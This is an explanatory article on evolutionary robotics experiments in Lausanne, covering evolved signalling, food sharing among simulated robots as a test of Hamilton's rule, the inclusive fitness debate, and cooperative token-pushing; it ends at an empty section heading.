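# Altruism and deception in evolved robots

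## How robots are bred, and the biological terms used to describe them

Evolutionary robotics is a way of designing robot controllers by repeated selection, recombination and mutation instead of by hand. A controller is the small neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds and other actions. The experimenter starts with many random controllers, tries each one on a task, keeps the ones that score best, and makes altered copies of them for the next round. Alan Turing suggested a similar idea in the 1950s, but Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, date the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s. Engineers took up the method to get controllers that they could not easily write themselves. Biologists took it up later to watch social behaviour evolve in populations of robots.

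Much of that biological work took place in Lausanne, Switzerland, where the roboticist Dario Floreano and the evolutionary biologist Laurent Keller both supervised two doctoral students, Markus Waibel and Sara Mitri. For their first paper on communication, in 2007, the group gave foraging robots lamps and studied when they would signal food to one another. Waibel's thesis, from the same year, covered food sharing and loads too heavy for one robot, and an article on the heavy loads followed in 2009. Mitri's *The evolution of communication in robots* lists later papers from the lamp work, including one from 2009 on robots with conflicting interests and one from 2011 on relatedness and honest signals. In 2011 the group also published a test of Hamilton's rule, a 1964 formula that predicts when altruism spreads. A 2012 review with Steffen Wischmann covered the use of robots as models of social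 behaviour.

### One generation, step by step

In the lamp experiments that Mitri (2009) describes in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, ten tracked robots start at random positions in a simulated arena three metres square. Each robot is about 12 centimetres across, with a camera that sees red and blue light in all directions and a ring of blue lamps around its body. Two objects in the arena glow red and look identical from a distance. One counts as food and the other as poison, and a robot can tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which is grey at the food and black at the poison.

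How a robot reacts to what it senses depends on its genome, a string of 264 bits. The genome encodes 33 connection weights of eight bits each, so each weight takes one of 256 values between −1 and 1. The weights link eleven inputs to three outputs. Eight inputs carry the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the camera's view. Another detects food under the robot, another detects poison there, and the last, called the bias, is always −1, so that the robot does something even when its sensors detect nothing. Two outputs drive the tracks and the third controls the lamps. In the first generation the bits are random, and the robots mostly move around aimlessly.

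A trial lasts one minute, which the simulator divides into 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. A robot gains a point for every step it spends on the food and loses a point for every step on the poison. Its performance is its total points divided by the number of steps. Biologists would call this its fitness, because the robot's chance of leaving descendants depends on it. A robot that reaches the food after 30 seconds and stays there scores 0.5. Each group goes through ten trials, and the scores are averaged.

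Using the lamp does not directly change a robot's result on this score, so lamp behaviour can evolve only through its effect on which robots reach the food. Selection on a score often produces behaviour that nobody specified. In an earlier experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, round robots with six distance sensors on one side and two on the other evolved to drive through a maze without hitting the walls. The score did not favour either direction of travel, but the best robots ended up driving with the six-sensor side in front, because the ones that went the other way kept hitting corners. The best robots also settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed too slowly for anything faster.

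After the trials, the program ranks the population of 1,000 robots (100 groups of ten) and keeps 200 as parents. It draws pairs of parents at random. With a probability of 0.2, it performs crossover, which means cutting both genomes at the same random point and swapping the ends, and then keeps one of the two results. Finally, mutation changes each bit with a probability of 0.01. This changes 2.6 bits per genome on average, and only about 7% of new genomes have no mutations.

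The program then forms new groups in one of two ways. For groups of clones, it makes 100 new genomes and copies each one ten times. For mixed groups, it makes 1,000 new genomes and assigns them to groups at random. Mixed populations therefore try ten times as many genomes per generation but test each one a tenth as much, which matters when comparing the raw scores of the two. Clones still move differently from one another because each sees the arena from a different position.

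Mitri repeated the cycle for 500 generations, in 20 replicates per condition. A replicate is one independently evolved population, started from fresh random genomes. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, made a robot's chance of passing on its genome proportional to its performance, with no cut-off at the top fifth.

### A controller worked by hand

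To calculate the lamp output, the controller multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. The lamps light when the output, and therefore the weighted sum, is above zero.

This example uses invented weights and ignores the poison and camera inputs. Suppose the weight from the food sensor to the lamps is +0.6 and the weight from the bias is +0.2. Before the robot reaches food, the food input is 0 and the bias contributes 0.2 × (−1), so the sum is −0.2 and the lamps stay dark. When the robot is on the food, the food input is 1, so the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 and the lamps light. They stay lit for about a second after the robot drives off, because the food input fades by 5 per cent per step.

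A mutation can flip a single bit. If the eight bits work as an ordinary binary number, +0.6 corresponds to 11001100. Flipping the first bit gives 01001100, which is about −0.4. On the food, the sum is now −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, so the robot's light is off where it used to be on. Its behavior elsewhere depends on the bias weight.

| Food weight | Bias weight | Lamps in the open | Lamps on the food |
|---|---|---|---|
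| +0.6 | +0.2 | off (−0.2) | on (+0.4) |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | off (−0.2) | off (−0.6) |
| +0.6 | −0.2 | on (+0.2) | on (+0.8) |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | on (+0.2) | off (−0.2) |

An observer might call the robot in the first row helpful and the one in the last row secretive. Their controllers differ in the signs of two numbers, and neither contains a representation of another robot's beliefs or a plan to inform or mislead.

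### Why evolution runs in simulation

One replicate of 500 generations, with 100 groups per generation and ten one-minute trials per group, would take 347 days in a single real arena. Mitri's first experiment had four conditions with 20 replicates each, which would take 76 years. Waibel (2007) reports in *Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants* that an automated arena with real robots needed almost 12 days to run 50 hours of trials, including time for recharging, repositioning and breakdowns. Twenty computers simulated 781 days' worth of trials in less than one day.

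A drawback of simulation is that selection rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that exploits its flaws. Waibel mentions that evolved controllers tend to exploit perfectly circular objects and time that advances in discrete steps. Floreano and Keller list several remedies, such as testing each robot under varied conditions, adding noise to the physics that the simulator models badly, and occasionally checking controllers on real robots to correct the simulator.

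The Lausanne group loaded evolved genomes into real robots. Mitri reports that in the lamp experiments the real robots behaved as the simulated ones had. Waibel is more cautious about the same transfer, saying that the behaviour was similar in kind, but the published paper gave no figures for how well the real robots performed.

Waibel did report figures for the transfer from simulation to real robots. The task was to push small items, which one robot can move, and large ones, which take two. Waibel took the best team from each of 40 replicates and gave it 25 two-minute trials in simulation and 25 with real robots. Performance was 35.4 per cent lower on average with the real robots, which collected 73 per cent fewer small items and more than four times as many large ones. Waibel traced the discrepancy to collisions, which the simulator modelled crudely and whose outcomes were close to random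 in the real robots because of their protruding sensors and connectors. Evolution in simulation still helped, since random controllers scored about 80 per cent lower than the evolved ones on the same real robots. But the transfer did not preserve the balance between small and large items, which is what a study of cooperation examines.

The lamp task depends less on pushing, but the problem still applies in part. Revealing food puts a robot at a disadvantage because it leads to crowding. Only eight of the ten robots fit around the food, and they sometimes push one another off it. Without figures from the real arena, it is impossible to tell whether crowding disadvantages real robots as much as simulated ones.

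So the transfers checked that finished controllers work on physical robots. They did not check whether evolution among physical robots would take the same course, because all the selection had already happened in simulation. This is easy to overlook. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, lists the medium of the group's item-pushing experiments as ten physical robots in an arena, although Waibel had run the evolution in simulation.

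### Altruism, cues, signals and kin

The terms for the robots' evolved behavior, such as "altruism" and "deception", come from the study of animals, where they refer to effects on survival and reproduction and don't imply a motive.

Altruism is behaviour that costs the one who performs it and benefits someone else, with both counted over a lifetime. A robot is altruistic in this sense if it pushes a food item home and the points go to the rest of its group. Floreano and Keller reserve the word "cooperation" for acts that benefit both sides, while Mitri uses it for any behaviour selected because it helps the recipient. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* defines altruism more narrowly, limiting it to acts that indirectly help relatives. The Lausanne definition leaves kinship out, so finding altruism among relatives in the experiments is a discovery rather than a consequence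 of the definition.

A cue is information that a robot gives off without having been selected to do so. If robots flash their blue lamps at random but gather at the food, the food will be the brightest blue spot in the arena, and a newcomer could find it by driving towards the light. A signal evolved because of its effect on receivers, and it works because the receivers' response evolved too. For example, robots that have evolved to light up at food may live among robots that have evolved to drive towards blue light. A cue and a signal could look the same in a single trial. They differ in how the behaviour came about, so telling them apart requires a record of earlier generations.

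Relatedness, written r, is in these experiments the average chance that another robot in the group is a clone. To calculate it for a group of n robots, take each type of clone i, which makes up a share xᵢ of the group, and work out the chance that a groupmate of such a robot is of the same type:

Pᵢ = (n·xᵢ − 1) / (n − 1)

The group's average relatedness is r = Σ xᵢ·Pᵢ, where xᵢ is the share of robots with genome i and Pᵢ is the fraction of each one's groupmates that are its clones. In a group of eight with seven copies of one genome and one copy of another, each of the seven has six clones among its seven groupmates and the eighth robot has none, so r = 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. A 6:1:1 split gives 0.54. Relatedness in animals comes from family trees (full siblings have r = 0.5), but Waibel and colleagues argue that the average is what matters for these robots, because they cannot recognise their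 clones or remember past encounters. When r is 0, groupmates may still be similar, but no more so than robots taken from different groups.

The level of selection determines which robots become parents. Individual-level selection picks the robots with the highest scores, whatever group they were in, while group-level selection picks the members of the highest-scoring groups, whatever their own scores. A robot that scores 0.6 in a group with an average of 0.1 would probably become a parent only under individual-level selection, and an idler in a top group only under group-level selection. Floreano and Keller explain in *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots* that they used two settings to translate two biological explanations of altruism into a breeding program. Kin selection, the idea that a gene can spread by helping its copies in relatives, became the choice between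 clones and mixed groups, and group selection became the choice between individual-level and group-level selection.

### What robots offer a biologist

Ants and birds breed slowly, and communication leaves no fossils, so its evolution is hard to study in these animals. Bacteria breed fast, but researchers have struggled to measure the cost of a helpful act to the helper and its benefit to others. With robots, experimenters set both values. In the food-sharing experiments of Waibel and colleagues, a robot that kept an item received c points, while a robot that shared it received none and its seven groupmates split b points. Setting c to 1 and b to 2 gave a cost-to-benefit ratio of one half. Experimenters can also rerun evolution from scratch. If twenty populations evolve similarly under the same settings, that suggests the settings are responsible, while differences among the populations show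 how much was due to chance.

Mitri adds that a physical robot, or a faithful simulation of one, has the advantage of including features a modeller would not have thought of. In two studies of how cockroaches gather, a model with robots predicted the insects' behaviour better than one with simple software agents, because robots can hide behind objects and each other. Such unexpected features can be useful, but they can also be accidents of the hardware with no counterpart in any animal. In Mitri's survey of the field, about 72 per cent of the studies were exploratory, and only about a quarter of those produced a new testable hypothesis.

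Winfield's more fundamental objection is that the researchers choose which robots reproduce, so these experiments model animal breeding more closely than they model natural selection. The arenas are bare, the populations are small, and the robots start out with bodies and senses that someone designed for the task. Winfield therefore argues that such experiments can study how a backbone improves but not how backbones first arose. The same limit applies to the Lausanne experiments, where the robots had blue lamps and cameras that could see blue light before the first generation began. Evolution could change only when the lamps shone and how other robots responded.

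## When sharing food pays: the test of Hamilton's rule

A robot that gives its food away scores lower than one that keeps it, so selection on scores should eliminate sharing. It did in some of the Lausanne populations, but in others the robots ended up sharing nearly every item they collected. All the robots had the same bodies, arena and kind of controller. The populations differed only in how the experimenters composed the groups and how many points they gave for a shared item. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, combines these two factors in one formula.

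### Hamilton's rule

Altruism spreads, according to the rule, when

rb − c > 0

Here c is what the altruist loses by the act, b is what others gain, and r is the relatedness between them. Both c and b are measured in offspring for animals and in points for the robots. The condition can also be written r > c/b. *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) gives the textbook cases, in which helping a full sibling meets the condition if the gain is more than twice the loss, and helping a first cousin meets it if the gain is more than eight times the loss.

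Biologists usually explain the rule by counting copies of a gene, regardless of which animal carries them. Suppose a gene leads an animal to raise one fewer offspring so that its sister can raise three more. The sister has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, so on average the three extra offspring count as one and a half, against the one the altruist gave up. The gene becomes more common even though the altruist has fewer young.

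Helping strangers does not make a gene for altruism more common. A stranger is no more likely than average to carry the gene, so the help benefits carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their existing numbers, and only the altruist's loss changes the gene's frequency. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller write that for altruism to spread, the relative must share the gene "at above-random levels".

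For the robots, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose that every robot delivers one food item and either always keeps it, for c points, or always shares it, so that its seven groupmates split b points. A robot's score is then

w = c − c·p + b·q

where p is 1 for a sharer and 0 for a keeper, and q is the fraction of its groupmates that share. Each groupmate is a clone with probability r, and a clone of a sharer also shares. A groupmate that is not a clone is a random member of the population and shares as often as any other. So the fraction of sharers around a sharer is higher than the fraction around a keeper by exactly r, and sharers outscore keepers by rb − c on average.

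Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes the resulting change over one generation as

w̄·Δp̄ = (rb − c)·Var(p)

where w̄ is the average score, Δp̄ is the change in the fraction of sharers, and Var(p) is the variance of p, which is largest when half the population shares. Take c = 0.25, b = 1 and r = 0.5, with sharers making up half the population. Sharers average 0.75 points and keepers 0.5, so if parents reproduce in proportion to their scores, sharers go from 50 to 60 per cent of the population in one generation. When rb equals c, the right-hand side is zero and the fraction changes only by chance.

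### Eight robots and eight food items

Waibel and colleagues put simulated Alice robots, each two centimetres square and four centimetres high, into an arena 50 centimetres across with one white wall and the others black. Each group of eight robots had eight food items and ten one-minute trials. To earn anything, a robot had to find an item, line up with it and push it into a strip four centimetres wide along the white wall. Three infrared sensors detected objects up to three centimetres away. A fourth, mounted higher, let the robot tell food from other robots, and two light sensors let it locate the white wall.

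The controller passed these six inputs and a constant bias through three intermediate units to three outputs, using 33 connection weights. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the points for an item it delivered. Sharing affected only how the program credited the delivery, and the robots did not pass the item to one another.

The population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups of eight, and the experimenters gave it one of five levels of relatedness. Random assignment gave r = 0 and groups of eight clones gave r = 1. The three levels in between came from groups with clones in the proportions 7:1, 6:1:1 and 3:3:2. As calculated earlier, average relatedness is 0.75 in a 7:1 group and 0.54 in a 6:1:1 group. In a 3:3:2 group, six robots each have two clones among their seven groupmates and the other two each have one, so the average is (6 × 2/7 + 2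 × 1/7)/8 = 0.25. Waibel and colleagues report 0.7492 for the 7:1 groups and 0.2468 for the 3:3:2 groups because their definition also subtracts the small chance that two robots from the whole population are clones.

Average relatedness works in Hamilton's rule, even though the odd robot in a 7:1 group has no relatives there, because a genome has no influence on whether the program copies it seven times or once. With c = 0.25 and b = 1, a clone that shares an item loses 0.25 points and its six fellow clones gain 6/7 between them, a net gain of about 0.61 for their genome. When the odd robot shares, its genome loses 0.25. Seven robots in eight are clones, so the average gain is 7/8 × 0.607 − 1/8 × 0.25 = 0.5. Hamilton's rule gives the same number directly, as 0.75 × 1 − 0.25.

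With the same cost and benefit, the net value of sharing is −0.25 among unrelated robots, 0 in 3:3:2 groups and +0.75 among eight clones. Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios. The table shows the net value of sharing one item in each combination, with b set to 1 and relatedness rounded.

| c/b | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
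|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.24 | +0.49 | +0.74 | +0.99 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

Hamilton's rule therefore predicts sharing in ten combinations, keeping in eleven, and no preference in the four on the diagonal. With 20 replicates of each combination, the experiment covered 500 separately evolved populations.

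The lowest ratio is 0.01 because a ratio of zero removed selection for collecting food in groups of unrelated robots. Because a kept item was worth nothing, a robot in such a group gained nothing for its genome by delivering food, whether it kept the item or shared it. Many of these populations went extinct because no robot collected any food.

Sharing also raises the group's total score whenever b is larger than c. At c = 0.25 and b = 1, a group that delivers all eight items scores two points if every robot keeps its food and eight if every robot shares. A population of unrelated robots that evolves to keep everything therefore gets a quarter of the points it could have had by sharing the same deliveries.

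### What evolved

In the first generation, the robots shared about half of the few items they delivered. Over 500 generations, deliveries rose quickly, and sharing rose close to 100 per cent where r was greater than c/b and fell close to zero where r was smaller. When c/b was 0.01, robots at every level of relatedness above zero shared nearly everything, but unrelated robots kept nearly everything, even though a robot that shared lost only a hundredth of what the others gained.

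Sharing never quite reached 0 or 100 per cent, though it came closer the further r was from c/b. Waibel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mutation, which keeps producing a few robots with the wrong setting. Selection against these robots is weaker when r is near c/b, so more of them accumulate.

The four treatments on the diagonal, where r equalled c/b, are the most demanding part of the test because Hamilton's rule predicts that selection there favours neither sharing nor keeping. Average sharing stayed near the starting value of one half (p > 0.368 in all four). That alone would be weak evidence, since mutation could also hold every population near one half, but the replicate populations spread out. Waibel and colleagues measured the spread as the variance between replicates divided by the largest variance possible at that average, which runs from 0 when all populations share equally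 to 1 when each shares everything or nothing. It was 0.204 where r equalled c/b, against 0.018 where r was greater and 0.015 where r was smaller. At an average of one half, 0.204 means a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. Under identical conditions, some populations had drifted towards sharing and others towards keeping, as expected from chance when neither option gives higher fitness.

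The study's abstract states that Hamilton's rule "always accurately predicts the minimum relatedness" that altruism needs. Relatedness was set in steps of about a quarter, so the populations above and below r = c/b only place the switch to altruism somewhere between two tested values. Most of the evidence for a more exact switching point comes from the populations at r = c/b, where the level of altruism drifted.

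### Sharing without recognising kin

The robots could not recognize their relatives, because they all looked alike and started from random positions, and these results did not require them to. A robot in a 7:1 group gave the one robot that was not its clone the same seventh of a shared item that each clone received.

Each robot treated all its groupmates alike, so none chose between helping a twin and helping a sibling. Newspaper accounts tended to obscure this. The Los Angeles Times' *Simulation upholds a theory of natural selection* (2011) reported that robots were about twice as likely to help their identical twins as their other siblings, but that difference was between separately evolved populations. The article also described the groups with r near 0.5 as robots that shared about half their genes. In these groups, six robots were clones of each other and the other two were unrelated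 to anyone.

So the experimenters produced altruism by changing which genomes were grouped together. Animals can also live among relatives without recognising them, for instance when the young stay near the nest. Waibel and colleagues compare their clone groups to insect colonies, where workers help a queen who is their mother.

They also conclude that kin selection needs neither special genes for altruism nor sophisticated cognition. The point about cognition is plainly right for a controller with 33 weights. Whether altruism needs special genes depends on how the genes in this controller work, which they examined separately.

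### Tangled genomes

Textbook derivations of Hamilton's rule often assume that genes have small effects that add up. Real genes often affect several traits (pleiotropy) and change one another's effects (epistasis). Both are common in neural networks, because each weight affects more than one output or acts through units that also receive input from other weights. Waibel told the Los Angeles Times that he was surprised the robots followed the rule so closely despite such complications.

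To measure them, the group used the final generation of two treatments, one where robots had evolved to keep food (r = 0.25, c/b = 0.75) and one where they had evolved to share it (r = 0.75, c/b = 0.25). In each treatment, they flipped one bit in a random gene of each of 4,000 robots and compared behaviour before and after over 100 trials. The flip moved a weight by 32 steps on its scale of 256, the median size of mutations during evolution.

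The evidence for pleiotropy is weaker than the article suggests. In the treatment where robots kept their food, 54 mutations out of 3,961 (1.36 per cent) significantly changed both the number of items a robot collected and the fraction it shared. Only 140 changed the sharing fraction, and chance could produce that many at a 5 per cent significance level. The evidence is clearer in the other treatment, where 565 mutations changed foraging, 432 changed sharing, and 189 changed both, about three times the 63 or so expected if the two kinds of change were independent.

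Epistasis, in which one mutation changes the effect of another, was common in both treatments. The group added a second mutation to robots with and without the first one, and its effect on performance differed in 59.3 per cent of cases in one treatment and 58.4 per cent in the other. Many mutations also had large effects, with over 40 per cent changing a robot's foraging by more than a quarter.

Hamilton's rule held even in populations where genes interfered with one another and a single mutation could ruin a robot's performance. But this interference was between the weights in each robot's controller, and it did not change the effects of sharing. However the weights produced the decision to share, the robot lost exactly c and the rest of the group gained exactly b.

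### What the designers fixed in advance

Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that their robots broke all the usual assumptions behind Hamilton's rule except the additivity of costs and benefits. They argue that epistasis is "conceptually similar" to a failure of additivity, since in both cases the effect of one gene depends on another. The similarity is limited, because epistasis between two weights in one robot changes which behaviours mutation can easily produce. An interaction between two robots, such as a shared item that is worth more to a robot that also shares, instead changes which behaviours increase fitness.

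In nature, a meal is worth more to a starving animal than to a full one, and two animals hunting together may catch more than twice what one would alone. Waibel and colleagues name these synergies as a main reason why biologists cannot reliably measure the benefit b and the cost c in the wild. Their arena excluded such effects, which made a numerical test possible but also meant that the experiment avoided the hardest part of the problem.

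The designers also built in the altruistic act. Every controller had an output for sharing from the first generation, and random weights switched it on about half the time, so evolution only had to preserve sharing or remove it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a helpful act could arise in animals that have never performed it. The group's experiments on pushing heavy loads had no built-in output for helping. Sharing also took no time or effort, and a robot could not do it badly.

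Competition was also simple. Robots helped one another within groups of eight but competed for parenthood against all 1,600, so a robot that helped a clone was hardly ever helping a rival. Animals that live among relatives often compete with them for food, nests or mates. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) models such a case, in which individuals who mix less have more closely related partners but also compete with them more. In its simulations, higher relatedness made cooperation less likely.

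The charge that the experimenters programmed Hamilton's rule into the experiment does not hold up, however, because r did not appear in the score they used to select robots. Waibel and colleagues say that they selected robots on "inclusive fitness", a term that Hamilton invented and Wild and West define carefully. Hamilton's quantity starts with an individual's own offspring, removes those due to help from others, and adds the individual's effects on its relatives, each multiplied by r. Choosing parents by that quantity would have written r into the program and made the test circular. Their score instead counted the items that a robot kept, at c points each, and the items that others shared with it, at b/7 points each. It included help received and left out help given. Relatedness affected the outcome only because some of the robots that received the food carried the giver's genome.

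Wild and West show that counting both the help an altruist gives and the help it receives from relatives inflates the benefit of altruism. This mistake would make the value of sharing 2rb − c, so robots with r = 0.25 and c/b = 0.5 would neither gain nor lose by sharing. In the simulation, such robots evolved to keep their food, as the correct value, rb − c, predicts.

### The dispute over the rule

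The experiment was published in May 2011, during a dispute over inclusive fitness theory. The previous August, three Harvard researchers, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, had attacked the theory in *Nature*. Their subject was eusociality, the way of life of ants, termites and some bees, in which most colony members help raise the young of others instead of breeding. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that inclusive fitness theory was like an ancient epicycle in the solar system, one of the extra circles that astronomers once added to planets' orbits to make a wrong model fit observations.

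Nowak and colleagues argue that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds", as one section heading in their article puts it. They agree that models often produce a condition of the form "something > c/b", but say that the something is usually not relatedness. In their view, inclusive fitness needs weak selection, meaning that all individuals have nearly the same fitness, as well as effects that add up between pairs of individuals and special kinds of population structure. They add that a proper test would have to calculate the prediction for a particular case and measure every quantity in it, and that nobody had done this.

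The robot study comes close to that proposed test. Waibel and colleagues set r, b and c in advance, calculated where the switch to sharing should occur, and observed it there. The study also bears on one of the three objections, because the rule held even though mutations in the robots had strong effects. It does not bear on the other two, because the benefits of a shared item added up across groupmates and the groups had about the simplest structure possible.

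Nowak and colleagues raise a further objection that no result from these robots could answer. They say that wherever inclusive fitness works, it gives the same answer as ordinary natural selection, so a successful prediction does not count in its favour. With the robots, comparing the average scores of sharers and keepers already gives the switching point, and calling the resulting condition Hamilton's rule only gives it a name. Defenders of the theory accept the equivalence and do not consider it a flaw. Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, write that the theory rests on population genetics and so naturally makes the same predictions. They value it as a guide to what biologists should look for when the genes behind a trait are unknown.

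Their reply, with 137 signatories, came out about six weeks before the robot study. They denied that inclusive fitness theory requires weak selection, additivity or pairwise interactions, and called it as general as the genetical theory of natural selection. They cited sex ratios, the balance of sons and daughters that a parent produces, where they say inclusive fitness theory has explained up to 96 per cent of the variation across species. The sex ratio findings are far better evidence about animals than the robots could provide.

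Outside comment on the robot study split along the same lines. Nowak said that it "tells us nothing about whether Hamilton's rule makes a correct prediction" for real biological systems. MIT Technology Review repeated the remark but warned that he had a stake in the debate. The Los Angeles Times quoted the mathematical biologist Troy Day, who found the data convincing. Day also had a stake, having signed the reply to Nowak. Nowak's remark is fair, since no simulation can establish how much fitness ants or bacteria lose by helping. But the study does show that the rule's logic works without any special biology.

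Part of the disagreement arose because the two sides used the name "Hamilton's rule" for different things. A philosopher writing in LSE's *Where does altruism come from* (2015) points out that versions of the rule define cost, benefit and relatedness differently, and that some versions almost never hold. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, distinguishes two ways to define costs and benefits. The counterfactual method works them out from how much the altruist and the others would have had without the altruistic act. The regression method fits a line to the data on who had how many offspring and takes the cost and benefit from its slopes. The rule can fail under the counterfactual method but not under the regression method.

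The experimenters defined c and b as the changes in score when a robot shares, which is the counterfactual definition. Because these changes are additive, a regression on the robots' scores would give the same values. The study is therefore a good test of whether evolution follows Hamilton's rule, but it cannot show which definition is better.

### What a failure would look like

In a 2025 article, Van Veelen explains why a rule that always holds is not necessarily useful. In one example, the true effect of a trait on offspring number was purely quadratic, so the linear effect was zero. When Van Veelen fitted the usual linear equation to the simulated data, it balanced exactly, as it always must, and gave the right direction of selection, but its estimate of the linear effect was 0.984. A biologist who interpreted this estimate as the cost or benefit of the trait would have been badly wrong.

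His remedy is a family of rules, one for each way in which behaviour can affect offspring number. The simplest covers traits that affect only their owner. Hamilton's classic rule adds a separate effect on others, and van Veelen reports a consensus that it works when effects are linear and independent, which is exactly the robots' situation. A further rule, due to the biologist David Queller, adds an extra benefit b₁₁ that appears only when both sides are altruists:

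r·b + [r + (1 − r)·p̄]·b₁₁ > c

The fraction of altruists in the population, p̄, now appears in the condition, so whether altruism pays depends on how common it already is.

A small change to the robots' scoring would make the outcome depend on how common sharing is at the start. Suppose the cost c is 0.5, the benefit b is 1 and the relatedness r is 0.25. The classic rule gives 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so sharing should disappear, and in the actual experiment it did. Now suppose shared food is worth half a point more in total to groupmates that share their own food, so that b₁₁ = 0.5. With half the population sharing, the benefit side of the rule is 0.25 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.56, which exceeds the cost, so sharing spreads. With a tenth sharing, it is about 0.41 and sharing declines. The tipping point is one third. Populations that start with random controllers, which share about half their items,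 would probably end up sharing, while a population that starts out keeping its food would continue to keep it, even with the same relatedness, costs and benefits.

Nobody could predict the outcome in that arena from r, b and c alone. Waibel and colleagues could have run the experiment in their existing simulator by changing a few lines of the scoring, and it would have tested the disputed part of the theory.

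Van Veelen concludes that whether Hamilton's rule holds is not a meaningful empirical question, and that researchers should instead ask how behaviour affects offspring number in a given species and pick the matching rule. The robots' designers already knew how behaviour affected offspring number because they had written the scoring formula. On this view, the study is a sound demonstration that evolving neural networks respond to linear incentives as the mathematics requires, but not the quantitative test of the rule described in its title.

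The University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) prematurely presents van Veelen's work as closing the debate. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the article, welcomes the framework because real cooperation often is not linear, but notes that neither van Veelen's method nor the regression method predicts the outcome of selection. In November 2026, Wild and West defended the classic framework again. They deal with synergy by splitting the extra benefit equally between the two sides, counting one half in the ordinary cost and the other in the ordinary benefit. They justify this partly by arguing that selection usually works through small changes. The robots' mutations were not small, so Wild and West's shortcut and Queller's extra term could give different results in an arena with synergy.

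Researchers disagree less about relatedness itself. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, still rejected the other side's models. But Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), replying in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, reported that Nowak and Allen no longer took the 2010 article to mean that relatedness is unimportant. A reviewer of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* also wrote that nearly everyone agrees relatedness can be a game changer. The robot experiments directly support the importance of relatedness, since changing which robots were grouped together was enough to turn robots that kept food into robots that shared it, even when the fitness effects of sharing stayed the same.

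Engineers can use this result without taking a side. In *Robots show the evolution of altruism*, Floreano told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that his team had derived an algorithm from the experiment for evolving cooperation in any type of robot and was using it to help flying robots keep formation. CORDIS gives no figures for the improvement. The experiment implies that if each group consists of clones, sharing will evolve whenever the group gains more from it than the sharing robot loses.

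## Costly teamwork and altruism without a sharing switch

In the test of Hamilton's rule, a robot shared its food through a controller output that took no time and could not fail. Two years earlier, the Lausanne group had published an experiment in which robots could help one another only by doing physical work. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, put ten simulated Alice robots into the same kind of arena, with tokens that stood for food. One robot could push a small token to the strip along the white wall. A large token moved only if at least two robots lined up and pushed it together.

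The controller had 32 connection weights and two outputs, one for each wheel. A robot helped by driving to a large token and staying there until another robot arrived, so helping had to evolve as part of how the robot drove.

### Three tasks, four ways of breeding

In the solo task, the arena held six small tokens, each worth one point to the robot that brought it home. In the cooperative task, it held four large tokens, and each one gave a point to every robot in the group, including those that had done nothing. The altruistic task combined the six small and four large tokens under the same scoring. A group that cleared the arena in the altruistic task earned 46 points, 40 of them from large tokens.

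Helping carries a cost in the altruistic task because the robots could be collecting small tokens instead. Suppose one robot is waiting at a large token and a second can either join it or push a small token home. The second robot gains one point either way, but joining also gives each of its nine groupmates a point, while taking the small token puts it one point ahead of them. The waiting robot is worse off, because it earns nothing until another robot comes. Waibel and colleagues call the helping altruistic because a robot that collects small tokens while others push large ones always outscores them. The cost is mostly lost time, so it is much less exact than the cost c that the experimenters set in the 2011 test.

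For each task, the researchers bred populations in four ways, pairing either clone groups or mixed groups with either individual-level or group-level selection. They ran 20 replicates of each combination of task and breeding method, for a total of 240 populations. Each population had 100 groups of ten robots and evolved for 300 generations, with ten three-minute trials per group in each generation. A robot's or group's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its performance.

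The level of selection made no detectable difference to clone groups in any task. This follows from the proportional rule, under which the breeding chances of ten identical robots add up to the breeding chance of their group. The result was the same when the experimenters bred only from the best 30 per cent.

| Task | Tokens | Highest group performance | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 6 small | Mixed groups, individual-level selection | Clone groups in the middle; mixed groups under group-level selection last |
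| Cooperative | 4 large | Clone groups | Mixed groups lower, whatever the level of selection |
| Altruistic | 6 small, 4 large | Clone groups | Mixed groups lower, whatever the level of selection |

On the cooperative task, the best clone groups scored up to 70 per cent higher than the mixed groups. On the altruistic task, mixed groups had similar scores under individual-level and group-level selection but behaved differently. Under individual-level selection, they collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under group-level selection, they collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, as the clone groups did.

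### Separating the causes

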